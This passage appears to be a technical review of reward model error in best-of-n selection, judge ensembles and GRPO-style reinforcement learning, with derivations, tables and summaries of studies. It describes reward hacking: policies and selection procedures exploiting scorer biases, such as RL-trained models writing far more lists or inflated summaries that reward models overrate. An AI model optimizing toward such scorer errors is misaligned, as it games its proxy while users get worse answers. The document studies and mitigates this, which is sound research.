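If the means differ by 1 and σ_c is 1, n* is about 3,000 when σ_w is 1.25, but only about 7 when σ_w is 1.5. In simulations with normal scores, accuracy peaked close to n*.

Even if the chance of picking a wrong answer approaches zero as n grows, it may do so slowly. It shrinks exponentially with n when correct answers can be recognised perfectly, but only roughly as a power of n when scores are normally distributed.

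Yano and colleagues then examined real scores from six highly ranked reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Their data covered 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each. Correct answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71%, incorrect answers also had the wider spread, so the normal model predicts an eventual fall.

For the four reward models in the table below, accuracy over all problems was still higher at n = 8,192 than at any smaller n. The point at which accuracy starts to fall can lie far beyond any practical n. Assuming that scores are normally distributed may also exaggerate the risk of a fall. On GSM8K, the incorrect answers' scores were skewed towards low values for all six reward models, and a long lower tail widens the spread without making an incorrect answer more likely to get the top score.

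Tail-tension early stopping, which is based on the same theory, tests for oversampling without labels. After at least 32 candidates, the system fits two overlapping normal distributions to their scores. It treats the group with the higher mean as correct and the other as incorrect. If the lower group has the wider spread and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of candidates already generated, the system stops and returns the best answer so far. The table shows accuracy on all problems and on those where overoptimization occurred.

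| Reward model | All, n = 32 | All, n = 8,192 | All, early stopping | Overoptimized, n = 32 | Overoptimized, n = 8,192 | Overoptimized, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Skywork 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 37.6% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Skywork 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 39.4% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

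Early stopping saved 21% to 32% of the computation at the largest n and left overall accuracy about the same. It prevented only part of the fall in accuracy on the overoptimized problems. The measured fall may be exaggerated. A draw of 8,192 answers from a fixed pool of 10,000 usually includes the pool's top-scoring answer, so the result for each problem depends heavily on one or two answers. Problems selected because their accuracy fell will include some where those answers were wrong by chance.

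The method can also mistake the incorrect group for the correct one, which could stop sampling just before accuracy recovers, but the conditions for this held in only 1.4% of cases.

### A warning from the highest-scoring answers

Gui and colleagues test for the same danger using labelled answers. They measure tail calibration by subtracting the average quality of all answers from the average quality of the highest-scoring ones. A negative value means that the highest-scoring answers are worse, on average, than an answer picked at random.

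They applied it to public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering 13 reward models and five tasks with checkable answers. The top four answers were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy there peaked at n = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. With three other reward models, accuracy fell as soon as n reached 2. By n = 32, it was down 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B.

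To turn the measure into a rule, the researchers calculated it on half of the prompts for each combination. If the measure was negative, they capped n at the value that did best on that half, then tested the cap on the other half. In the six failing combinations, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points over always using 32 candidates. A rule that picked at random but favoured high-ranked candidates raised accuracy by the same amount.

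Tail calibration had an AUC of 0.983 for predicting where a cap would help, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary rank accuracy had an AUC of 0.972, and the difference could be due to chance. Caps clearly helped in only nine of 130 tests, so these figures rest on few cases. A label-free measure, the spread of the top scores, had an AUC of only 0.355. Tail-tension stopping uses a different statistic, but this result is a reason to check any label-free warning against real answers.

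Another experiment held the answers fixed and changed only what the reward model received. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored them. When the reward model received both question and answer, accuracy did not clearly fall as n increased. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6.0 points by n = 256. The candidates were identical, so the change in their scores must have caused the fall. Hiding the question but keeping the usual chat format caused no clear fall, so the missing question doesn't fully explain the result. The unfamiliar format may have contributed.

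### How HedgeTune finds the best n

HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, estimates where true quality peaks. For best-of-n it has four steps:

1. Collect answers that have both a reward model score and a trusted measure of quality, such as the score of a stronger but slower model.
2. Replace each reward model score with its percentile u.
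3. Calculate how fast average quality changes as n increases, using ∫₀¹ Q(u)(1 + n log u)u^(n−1) du.
4. Search for the n at which this slope is zero, and round it to a whole number.

The factor 1 + n log u is positive only when u is above e^(−1/n), which at n = 50 means the top 2% of answers. The slope depends on how the quality of these answers compares with that of the other 98%, and adding candidates helps as long as the top answers are better in this comparison.

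A developer should calculate the percentiles separately for each prompt. If the answers to all prompts are ranked together, a large b(x) puts every answer to prompt x near the top, and shared error distorts the estimate.

HedgeTune can also set the temperature of soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). With λ = 0 the choice is random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Raising λ improves true quality as long as true quality and score percentile have a positive covariance among the selected answers. Quality peaks where that covariance reaches zero.

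If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, quality has at most one peak or dip as n changes, as Gui and colleagues prove, which makes the search simple. Khalaf and colleagues state a broader theorem with the same conclusion, but it does not hold as generally as they state it. Suppose the correct answers are those between the 50th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th. Best-of-n is then right 93% of the time at n = 6, 6% at n = 500 and 99% at n = 50,000.

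One of the HedgeTune experiments isolates idiosyncratic error by using 60,000 answers to a single prompt, so shared error cannot vary. The researchers made the score equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where they gave worse answers higher scores. When they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards.

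In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained reward models of 44 million parameters on preference labels from a larger reward model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning the temperature setting λ avoided the decline in cases where quality rose and then fell. When selecting by the small model's scores always lowered quality, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores those scores.

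Tuning n can at best bring a system to the peak of its existing curve. Soft selection can exceed that peak, but the gains vary. In the robot experiment, the best temperatures raised safe completion at 75 candidates from 48.7% to 53.0% with the weakly responding arm and from 47.8% to 52.2% with the strongly responding one. With position noise, the rate rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. The first two results exceed the 49.8% from always taking the accurate simulator's top score. The difference could be chance, but the simulator predicted only five steps ahead, so even its scores were an imperfect guide to finishing a task.

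### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

The "caution" method of Yu and colleagues changes the scores instead of n, on the assumption that a reward model is least reliable on unusual answers. The policy first writes ordinary answers to a set of training problems. A small network then learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer at one layer. Its predictions tend to be accurate for familiar kinds of answer and poor for unusual ones. During selection, the system subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each candidate's score and picks the candidate with the highest result.

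This training needs prompts but no quality labels. Calculating the penalty takes about as much compute as running the reward model. The table gives peak accuracy over all values of n, followed by accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
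| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy above the highest accuracy reached with the original scores at any n. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most familiar answer worked best.

It is surprising that the penalty helped beyond GSM8K, since the network had trained only on GSM8K answers. This may partly be because, if all the answers to a new kind of problem are unfamiliar to the network, the common part of their penalties cancels when the answers are compared, just as b(x) does.

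For a question about laundry, for example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For a question about rodents in a pet shop, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. Before the penalty, the wrong answer scored 0.15 and the correct answer scored 0.31 despite its much lower rank, so raw scores were clearly not comparable across prompts.

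The wrong answer also ignored the required format, while the correct one followed it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from detecting badly formatted answers rather than errors in the reward model. The penalty doesn't isolate idiosyncratic error either, because it lowers the score of any unusual answer, including an unusually good one.

Predicting the reward model's representations gave 81.0% on GSM8K at n = 512, compared with 74.9% for predicting the output of a random network, an older technique, at the same penalty weight. Larger predictors predicted more accurately but worked less well, apparently because they also learned to predict unusual answers.

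### When the winner must also beat an incumbent

The self-improvement loops of Hu and Tang include two comparisons. Four new versions of an instruction compete on a small set of test questions, and the best of them then has to beat the current instruction, called the incumbent. The measured gain of version k is

measured gain = true gain + c + η_k

All four versions share the error c, while η_k affects only version k. Like b(x) in best-of-n, c cancels when the versions are compared, so only the η_k can make the wrong one win. But the loop accepts the winner only if its measured gain is positive, and c can change the sign of that gain.

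Suppose all four versions are really 5 points worse than the incumbent, and the total error has a standard deviation of 8 points, which is realistic for 16 questions. The loop then accepts a harmful change 27% of the time if all of the error variance is common to the four versions, 54% if half is, and 71% if none is. Common error does harm here, unlike in best-of-n, but the same amount of version-specific error does more, because the loop picks whichever of the four versions has the most favorable error.

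In Hu and Tang's data, version-specific error made up 44% to 60% of the error variance. Their model predicted the average overstatement well for changes accepted in the first round. With 16 questions, the overstatement averaged 9.1 points, against a prediction of 9.0, although individual settings were off by several points. Later changes had to beat an incumbent that had won on the same questions, and their overstatement averaged 5.2 points, against a prediction of 9.7. Lock-in would explain the difference, because an incumbent's lucky score counts equally against every challenger, as a negative c would.

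The same overstatement occurs outside these loops. GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts, reported a gain of 38.8 points on a question-classification task with 16 validation questions, but the gain on separate questions was 19.2 points. On GSM8K, it reported a gain of 6.2 points for a prompt that was actually 0.9 points worse.

Hu and Tang's experiment separates common from candidate-specific error more explicitly than the others do. But its errors come from testing on too few questions, so a larger test shrinks both kinds. A reward model's bias toward long answers would remain no matter how many questions the developer used.

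### Whether a stronger reward model would be enough

Much of the evidence supports the objection that these corrections only treat symptoms and that developers should build better reward models instead. In the robot experiment, removing the added errors more than halved the rate of safety violations. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models overoptimized less. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, accuracy over all problems was still rising at n = 8,192, and early stopping did not help. Ordinary rank accuracy predicted the failures on public data almost perfectly, so better ranking would probably prevent most of them.

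But size alone doesn't guarantee better ranking. The 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-340B made results worse on programming problems even when it chose between only two answers. Good average accuracy can also hide failures on particular problems. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model did better overall than the 1.7-billion-parameter version, but both had a group of problems on which accuracy fell below 5%.

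Yu and colleagues argue that developers can collect examples of good answers but can't list every way to fool a reward model. Their evidence for this is limited, because the two newer reward models they tested on GSM8K had only about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. None of these experiments used a scorer as capable as the best models of late 2026.

A better reward model also gives developers a reason to use more candidates, so the selected answers come from a smaller fraction at the top of the ranking. Gui and colleagues prove that a test with a limited number of candidates can't rule out a drop in quality at larger n. A developer who raises n after improving the reward model therefore needs to check the quality of the selected answers again.

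## When several reward models make the same mistake

A developer who can't build a better reward model can score each candidate with several existing ones and average the scores, hoping that their mistakes cancel. How well they cancel depends on cross-judge error, the error that several models make on the same answer. There are four cases, because an error can be shared by several models or specific to one, and it can be equal for all candidates or differ between them.

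| | Equal for all candidates to a prompt | Different between candidates |
|---|---|---|
| **Particular to one judge** | Averaging shrinks it, but it never affected the choice | Averaging shrinks it, and the choice improves |
| **Common to all judges** | Averaging leaves it in place, but it doesn't affect the choice | Averaging leaves it in place, and it can change the choice |

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers and found a clear example of a dangerous shared error. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a phrase to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Their length errors differed, with an older model favouring wordy answers and several newer ones favouring concise answers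 even when these were wrong. Averaging the old and new models could cancel some of the length error, but it would preserve the error about uncertainty.

### How much averaging helps

Suppose J judges score the same candidates. Judge j's score is

s_j(x,a) = q(x,a) + b_j(x) + c(x,a) + u_j(x,a)

Here b_j is judge j's offset for the prompt. The error e_j consists of c, which all the judges share, and u_j, which is specific to judge j. Averaging the scores replaces b_j and u_j with their means but doesn't change c. The mean offset cancels when we compare candidates, even if every judge has a different offset.

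Let σ² be the variance of each judge's idiosyncratic error, and let ρ now be the correlation between two judges' errors on the same candidate. (Earlier, ρ was the correlation between two candidates' errors.) If the u_j are independent of c and of each other, ρ is the fraction of σ² that comes from c. The average error ē then has variance

Var(ē) = σ²(1/J + (J−1)ρ/J)

If J judges each have error variance σ², the variance of their average error is σ²/J when their errors are uncorrelated, but stays at σ² when they are perfectly correlated, however many judges there are. Afrin and Shihab express the same result as an effective number of judges, J / (1 + (J−1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. This number can never exceed 1/ρ.

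The table applies this to an earlier example, with 16 candidates, a quality variance of 1 and an idiosyncratic error variance of 4. It gives the expected improvement in quality over a random candidate under the normal model.

| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 1.47 | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| Unlimited | 1.77 | 1.10 | 0.86 |

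With a correlation of 0.4, nine judges are worth little more than two independent ones, which would give a gain of 1.02.

### How much error selection can find

The normal model assumes that error is independent of quality. Afrin and Shihab derive limits that don't need this assumption. They require only that the average error be *sub-Gaussian*, meaning roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some variance v. For n candidates (K in their notation), they prove that

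Expected overstatement ≤ b̄(x) + √(2v log n)

Expected regret ≤ 2√(2v log n)

where b̄(x) is the judges' mean offset. The argument for regret is short. The winner scores at least as high as the best candidate, so if its quality is lower, its error must be higher by at least the same amount. Regret therefore can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors in the set. Each of these is, on average, at most √(2v log n) away from zero. The offset is the same for both candidates, so it doesn't appear in the limit on regret.

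Averaging judges lowers these limits by reducing v, and adding candidates raises them. For normal errors with σ² = 4 and ρ = 0.4, averaging even an unlimited number of judges reduces v only to 1.6. With 1,000 candidates, the limit on overstatement, apart from the offset, is then 4.7, the same as for a single judge with 16 candidates.

These are worst-case limits and can be far from typical results. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of J, ρ and n with normal errors. Average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and average regret never exceeded 12%. The limits don't cover heavy-tailed errors, and they don't imply that quality keeps rising with n.

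### How often models make the same mistake

The value of an ensemble therefore depends on how correlated real models' errors are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 language models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers and architectures.

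Shared errors also affect a judge working alone. A judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges systematically overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured correlation among nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the tasks, MNLI and SNLI, asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. AlphaNLI asked which of two explanations is more plausible, and RewardBench asked which of two answers to a prompt is better. The last column gives the estimated accuracy of a majority vote if the judges' errors were independent.

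| Task | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

RewardBench is the most relevant task here. An error that raises both answers' scores equally can't reverse a judge's preference, so the mistakes that judges share on this task come from errors that favor one answer over the other, which are the dangerous kind.

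Some items are harder for every judge, and that alone would make the judges' errors correlate. To test how much of the correlation this explains on MNLI, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains only a small part of the original correlation.

The comparison with the best judge is weaker evidence against panels than it looks, because a developer needs correct labels to know which judge is best. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar gap on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper also found that when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

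Choosing judges from different developers helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel on MNLI, the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94.

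Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may achieve little. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Suppose two reward models each have an error rate of 20%. Reducing the correlation between their errors, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance of a joint mistake from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with classifiers that read the models' internal states. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced ρ by about 0.1, but joint mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the same change in pairing raised joint mistakes from 8.4% to 8.9%.

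### From pretraining seeds to convergence

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether reward models make less similar errors when their pretraining differs. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each resulting model five times on the same preference data to produce reward models. A *pretrain ensemble* combined five reward models from different pretraining runs, and a *finetune ensemble* combined five from the same run.

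All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when each picked the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time on both the summarization and dialogue tasks.

A larger reward model then compared the selected summaries with ordinary ones from the policy. With the largest reward models used for selection, summaries chosen by a pretrain ensemble won 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. More cautious ways of combining the scores, such as subtracting their standard deviation from the mean, made little difference overall.

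Training against the ensembles exposed mistakes that all the members made. In the dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data contained lists, but after reinforcement learning roughly 50% of the model's answers did. In one summarization task, summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. In another, which rewarded factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models extrapolated in the same way to answers far from their training data, so disagreement among them did not reveal these errors.

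In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) assume that the J reward models in such an ensemble are independent draws from some training process, and write r̄ for the reward function that the process produces on average. They prove that as J grows, the true quality of a policy optimized perfectly against the ensemble's mean, with a fixed KL penalty, approaches that of a policy optimized against r̄. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√J.

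The ensemble leads to the best policy for that penalty if r̄ equals true quality. But if r̄ overrates lists, adding models leads to a policy that writes too many lists. An error in r̄ that is the same for every answer to a prompt is harmless because it doesn't change the optimal policy.

The theorem is of little use for deciding how many models are enough, because its worst-case constant can be huge. The constant is e^(2R/λ)/λ, where R is the largest possible size of a reward and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. With R = 1 and λ = 0.1, it is nearly five billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments. They assume that the models are drawn independently, which fits models that differ by random seed better than it fits a panel of several companies' products.

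### An audit of 31 panels

Afrin and Shihab ran a more controlled comparison of ensembles in best-of-n. They took five open reward models, three of them from the DeBERTa family, and formed all 31 possible panels of one to five models. Every panel scored the same 32 candidates for each GSM8K problem, and they measured quality with an exact check of the answer. The candidates came from a very small language model (360 million parameters) that solved only 3% of problems per attempt.

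On average, the full panel of five judges chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). After removing the prompt offset, averaging the judges' scores reduced overstatement of the winning score by 10.7 points, nearly four times the improvement in choosing correct answers.

The researchers also compared the plain mean with five other rules for the full panel. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct candidate among the 32.

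| Rule | Problems with a correct choice |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, chosen on separate data | 9 |
| CARE, which models the judges' common influences | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum score | 13 |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on measured error correlations | 13 |

No rule clearly beat the plain mean on the quality of the chosen answers. A difference of one problem is far too small to rank the rules, and the test could have missed a modest benefit. Kohli's results also suggest that weighting helps little. Excluding a method that gave unstable results, the best weighting rule closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Giving more weight to the more reliable judges can't remove an error that all the judges make to the same degree.

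### What agreement between judges can't show

Suppose five judges each give a wordy answer 0.9 and a short answer 0.6. The wordy answer may be better, or all five judges may overrate it by the same amount. As with a single reward model, counting part of the error as true quality leaves every score unchanged. If that part is the same for every judge, the differences between judges don't change either, as Afrin and Shihab show. We therefore can't calculate the common part of the error, c, from the scores alone without assumptions about how the errors behave.

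Disagreement measures a different part of the error. If the judges have the same offset for a prompt, the expected variance between their scores for an answer is

(J−1)/J · Var(u)

which doesn't contain c. Judges who disagree a lot can still have an accurate average if their separate errors cancel, and judges who agree can all be wrong. Judges with different offsets also disagree more, even though those offsets don't affect the choice.

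Agreement among judges still carries some information. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the time otherwise. But the panel was wrong on 9.1% of its unanimous items, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous items.

Agreement between models was a worse guide to accuracy in *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), where sixteen language models rated transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. Their ratings matched each other more closely than they matched those of trained observers. The study also compared the ratings with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned. Using only unanimous judgments, or giving more weight to models that did well on teaching benchmarks, made the ratings match these estimates less closely. The choice of model and prompt reliably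 accounted for only 15% of the error. The estimates are noisy and cover a whole school year, while each rating was based on part of one lesson, so even perfect ratings would have matched them imperfectly.

Logic can sometimes reveal a shared mistake when outside information is missing. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake, whichever claim is true.

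After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct verdict. The check also requires pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, and most open-ended answers can't be paired this way.

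### When noisy labels look like a common mistake

Quality labels can reveal mistakes that judges share, but errors in the labels can also look like shared mistakes. Suppose the label for an answer is q + η, where η is random noise with variance τ². Subtracting the label from judge j's score leaves e_j − η, apart from the offset. The same η appears in every judge's measured error, so it adds τ² to the variance of each error and to the covariance of every pair.

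For example, suppose the judges' errors are independent, and both the errors and the label noise have a variance of 1. Each measured error then has a variance of 2, and each pair has a covariance of 1, so the measured correlation is 0.5. A researcher would conclude that no panel could be equivalent to more than two independent judges, even though a panel of ten would actually be equivalent to ten.

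In an earlier audit, Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models counted as only about 1.5 effective judges, but they measured error against another reward model, whose own noise would lower that number. Kohli's labels are the majority votes of 100 people, which can be close to arbitrary when people are divided. On MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of votes was 2.67 instead of 2.18, still far below nine, so label noise explains only a little of the correlation there.

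Afrin and Shihab propose labeling each answer twice, with each label's noise independent of the other's and of the judges' errors. A researcher calculates each judge's error once from each label, then takes the covariance between the two versions, which removes the noise on average. In a simulation where the average error's true variance was 0.625, a single label gave estimates of up to 1.626 as the noise increased, while two labels gave 0.621 to 0.623.

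Labels with independent noise are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab used two reward models from different families as labels, their rank correlation was 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The measured regret on the open-ended prompts was 4.0 with one model's labels and 7.3 with the other's.

If the label contains the same mistake as the judges, subtraction hides the mistake instead. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this. They used one evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models in the ensemble, and another, PaLM 2, that was not. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made answers worse.

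Even with good labels, it takes a lot of data to certify that little shared error remains. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee for best-of-n that uses two labelled candidates from each prompt. Subtracting one candidate's error from the other's removes the prompt offset. They tested the guarantee on GSM8K with 80 pairs. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for uncertainty in that estimate was about 0.61. In all 855 combinations they tried, the resulting limits on error and regret were no tighter than what the range of the scores already guaranteed. Shrinking the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

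## Reinforcement learning with shared and independent noise

Averaging several judges can't remove an error that they all make, but that error doesn't affect best-of-n if it is the same for every candidate. Such an error also cancels on average in reinforcement learning, even though scores for many different prompts all change one set of weights. If a reward model overrates every answer to a prompt equally, the average update doesn't push the policy towards whatever it happens to write there. Idiosyncratic error doesn't cancel, and how much harm it does depends on whether it changes each time a prompt recurs in training.

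### Why shared error has no average effect

The usual training algorithms are policy-gradient methods. The policy writes an answer a to a prompt x, and the algorithm changes the weights in proportion to

s(x,a) · ∇ log π(a|x)

Here π(a|x) is the probability that the policy writes the answer a, and ∇ log π(a|x) is the direction to move the weights to make a more likely. As Lambert explains, a positive multiplier makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

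A shared error adds b(x) to the multiplier for every answer. Averaged over the answers the policy might write, this contributes

Σ π(a|x) · b(x) · ∇ log π(a|x) = b(x) · Σ ∇π(a|x) = b(x) · ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π · ∇ log π = ∇π. The second uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their gradients sum to zero. The contribution of b(x) is therefore zero for each prompt, and so is the total over all prompts, even though they share weights. The same sum with e(x,a) in place of b(x) is generally not zero, and it pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates.

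Shared error also drops out of the policy that training would reach if it ran to the exact optimum with a KL penalty. Let β be the strength of the penalty (unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves) and π₀ the starting policy. The optimum is

π*(a|x) = π₀(a|x) · exp(s(x,a)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(a|x) · exp(s(x,a)/β) over all answers. Adding b(x) to the scores multiplies the numerator and every term of Z(x) by exp(b(x)/β), which cancels. This cancellation explains Rafailov and colleagues' result on equivalent reward functions. Idiosyncratic error stays in the formula as a factor of exp(e/β). If β is 0.1 and the reward model overrates one of two equally good answers by 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the overrated answer by e⁵, or about 148.

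### Four scores, with and without error

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of G answers, and the algorithm replaces each score with a group-relative advantage:

A_i = (s_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose four answers deserve scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The table shows their advantages when the scores are correct, when all of them are 5 points too high, and when only the worst answer's score is 5 points too high.

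| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Advantages | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Scores with shared error | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Advantages | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Scores with error on answer 1 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Advantages | 0.51 | −1.52 | −0.17 | 1.18 |

The shared error has no effect on training. The error on answer 1 makes training reinforce the worst answer, and it also affects answers that the reward model scored correctly. Answer 3 still scores 6, but the group's mean is now above 6, so training makes that answer less likely. Within this group, the 5-point error splits into b = 1.25 for every answer, and e = 3.75 for answer 1 and −1.25 for each of the others.

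Dividing by the standard deviation limits how much an error in one answer's score can change that answer's advantage. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that no advantage can exceed √(G−1), which is 1.73 for four answers. But a large error almost erases the differences between the other answers' advantages. If answer 1's score were 100 points too high, the advantages would be 1.73, −0.63, −0.58 and −0.53, so the best answer would be penalised almost as much as the second worst.

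### Extra variance without a baseline for each prompt

The proof that shared error cancels applies to the average update, but a real training step uses a limited sample of answers. Suppose a policy's only weight is the log-odds of answering a question correctly, and it gives the right answer half the time. Right answers should score 1 and wrong answers 0. A right answer changes the weight by half its score, and a wrong answer by minus half its score. The average change is 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

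With a shared error of 10, a right answer pushes the weight by +5.5 and a wrong one by −5. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is 5.25, so training would need 441 times as many samples as without the error to estimate the push equally well. A shared error can also help. An error of −0.5 makes the scores 0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, so every answer pushes the weight by 0.25.

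Algorithms are designed to get this benefit by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the average score for the prompt. PPO uses a second model's prediction as its baseline, which can include b(x) if that model learns to predict it. Subtracting a single average over all prompts, like the shift in InstructGPT, does not remove the differences between prompts.

GRPO's baseline is the group mean, which contains b(x) exactly. It also contains the score of the answer being judged, whereas the usual proof requires a baseline that doesn't depend on that answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show why this is harmless:

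s_i − (mean of all G scores) = [(G−1)/G] · (s_i − mean of the other G−1 scores)

Including the answer's own score only shrinks the difference by a constant factor, which is 7/8 for a group of eight.

### What division by the standard deviation changes

Subtracting the mean removes shared error. Dividing by the standard deviation is a separate step, and it changes what training optimizes. Bay and Yearick work this out for rewards of 0 or 1. If k of the G answers are right, the standard deviation is

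σ = √(k(G−k)) / G

The update points from the wrong answers towards the right ones. Its size is proportional to σ if the advantages are divided by σ, and to σ² if they aren't, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO. With division, a group with one right answer in eight therefore gets an update 66% as large as an evenly split group with the same contrast between right and wrong answers, compared with 44% without division.

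If rewards are not divided by their standard deviation within each group of answers, training raises the average success rate. With this division and large groups, it raises the average of 2·arcsin(√p), where p is the success rate on a prompt. A small gain at a success rate of 1% then counts about five times as much as the same gain at 50%. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, the reward produces no update. Bay and Yearick calculate that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates.

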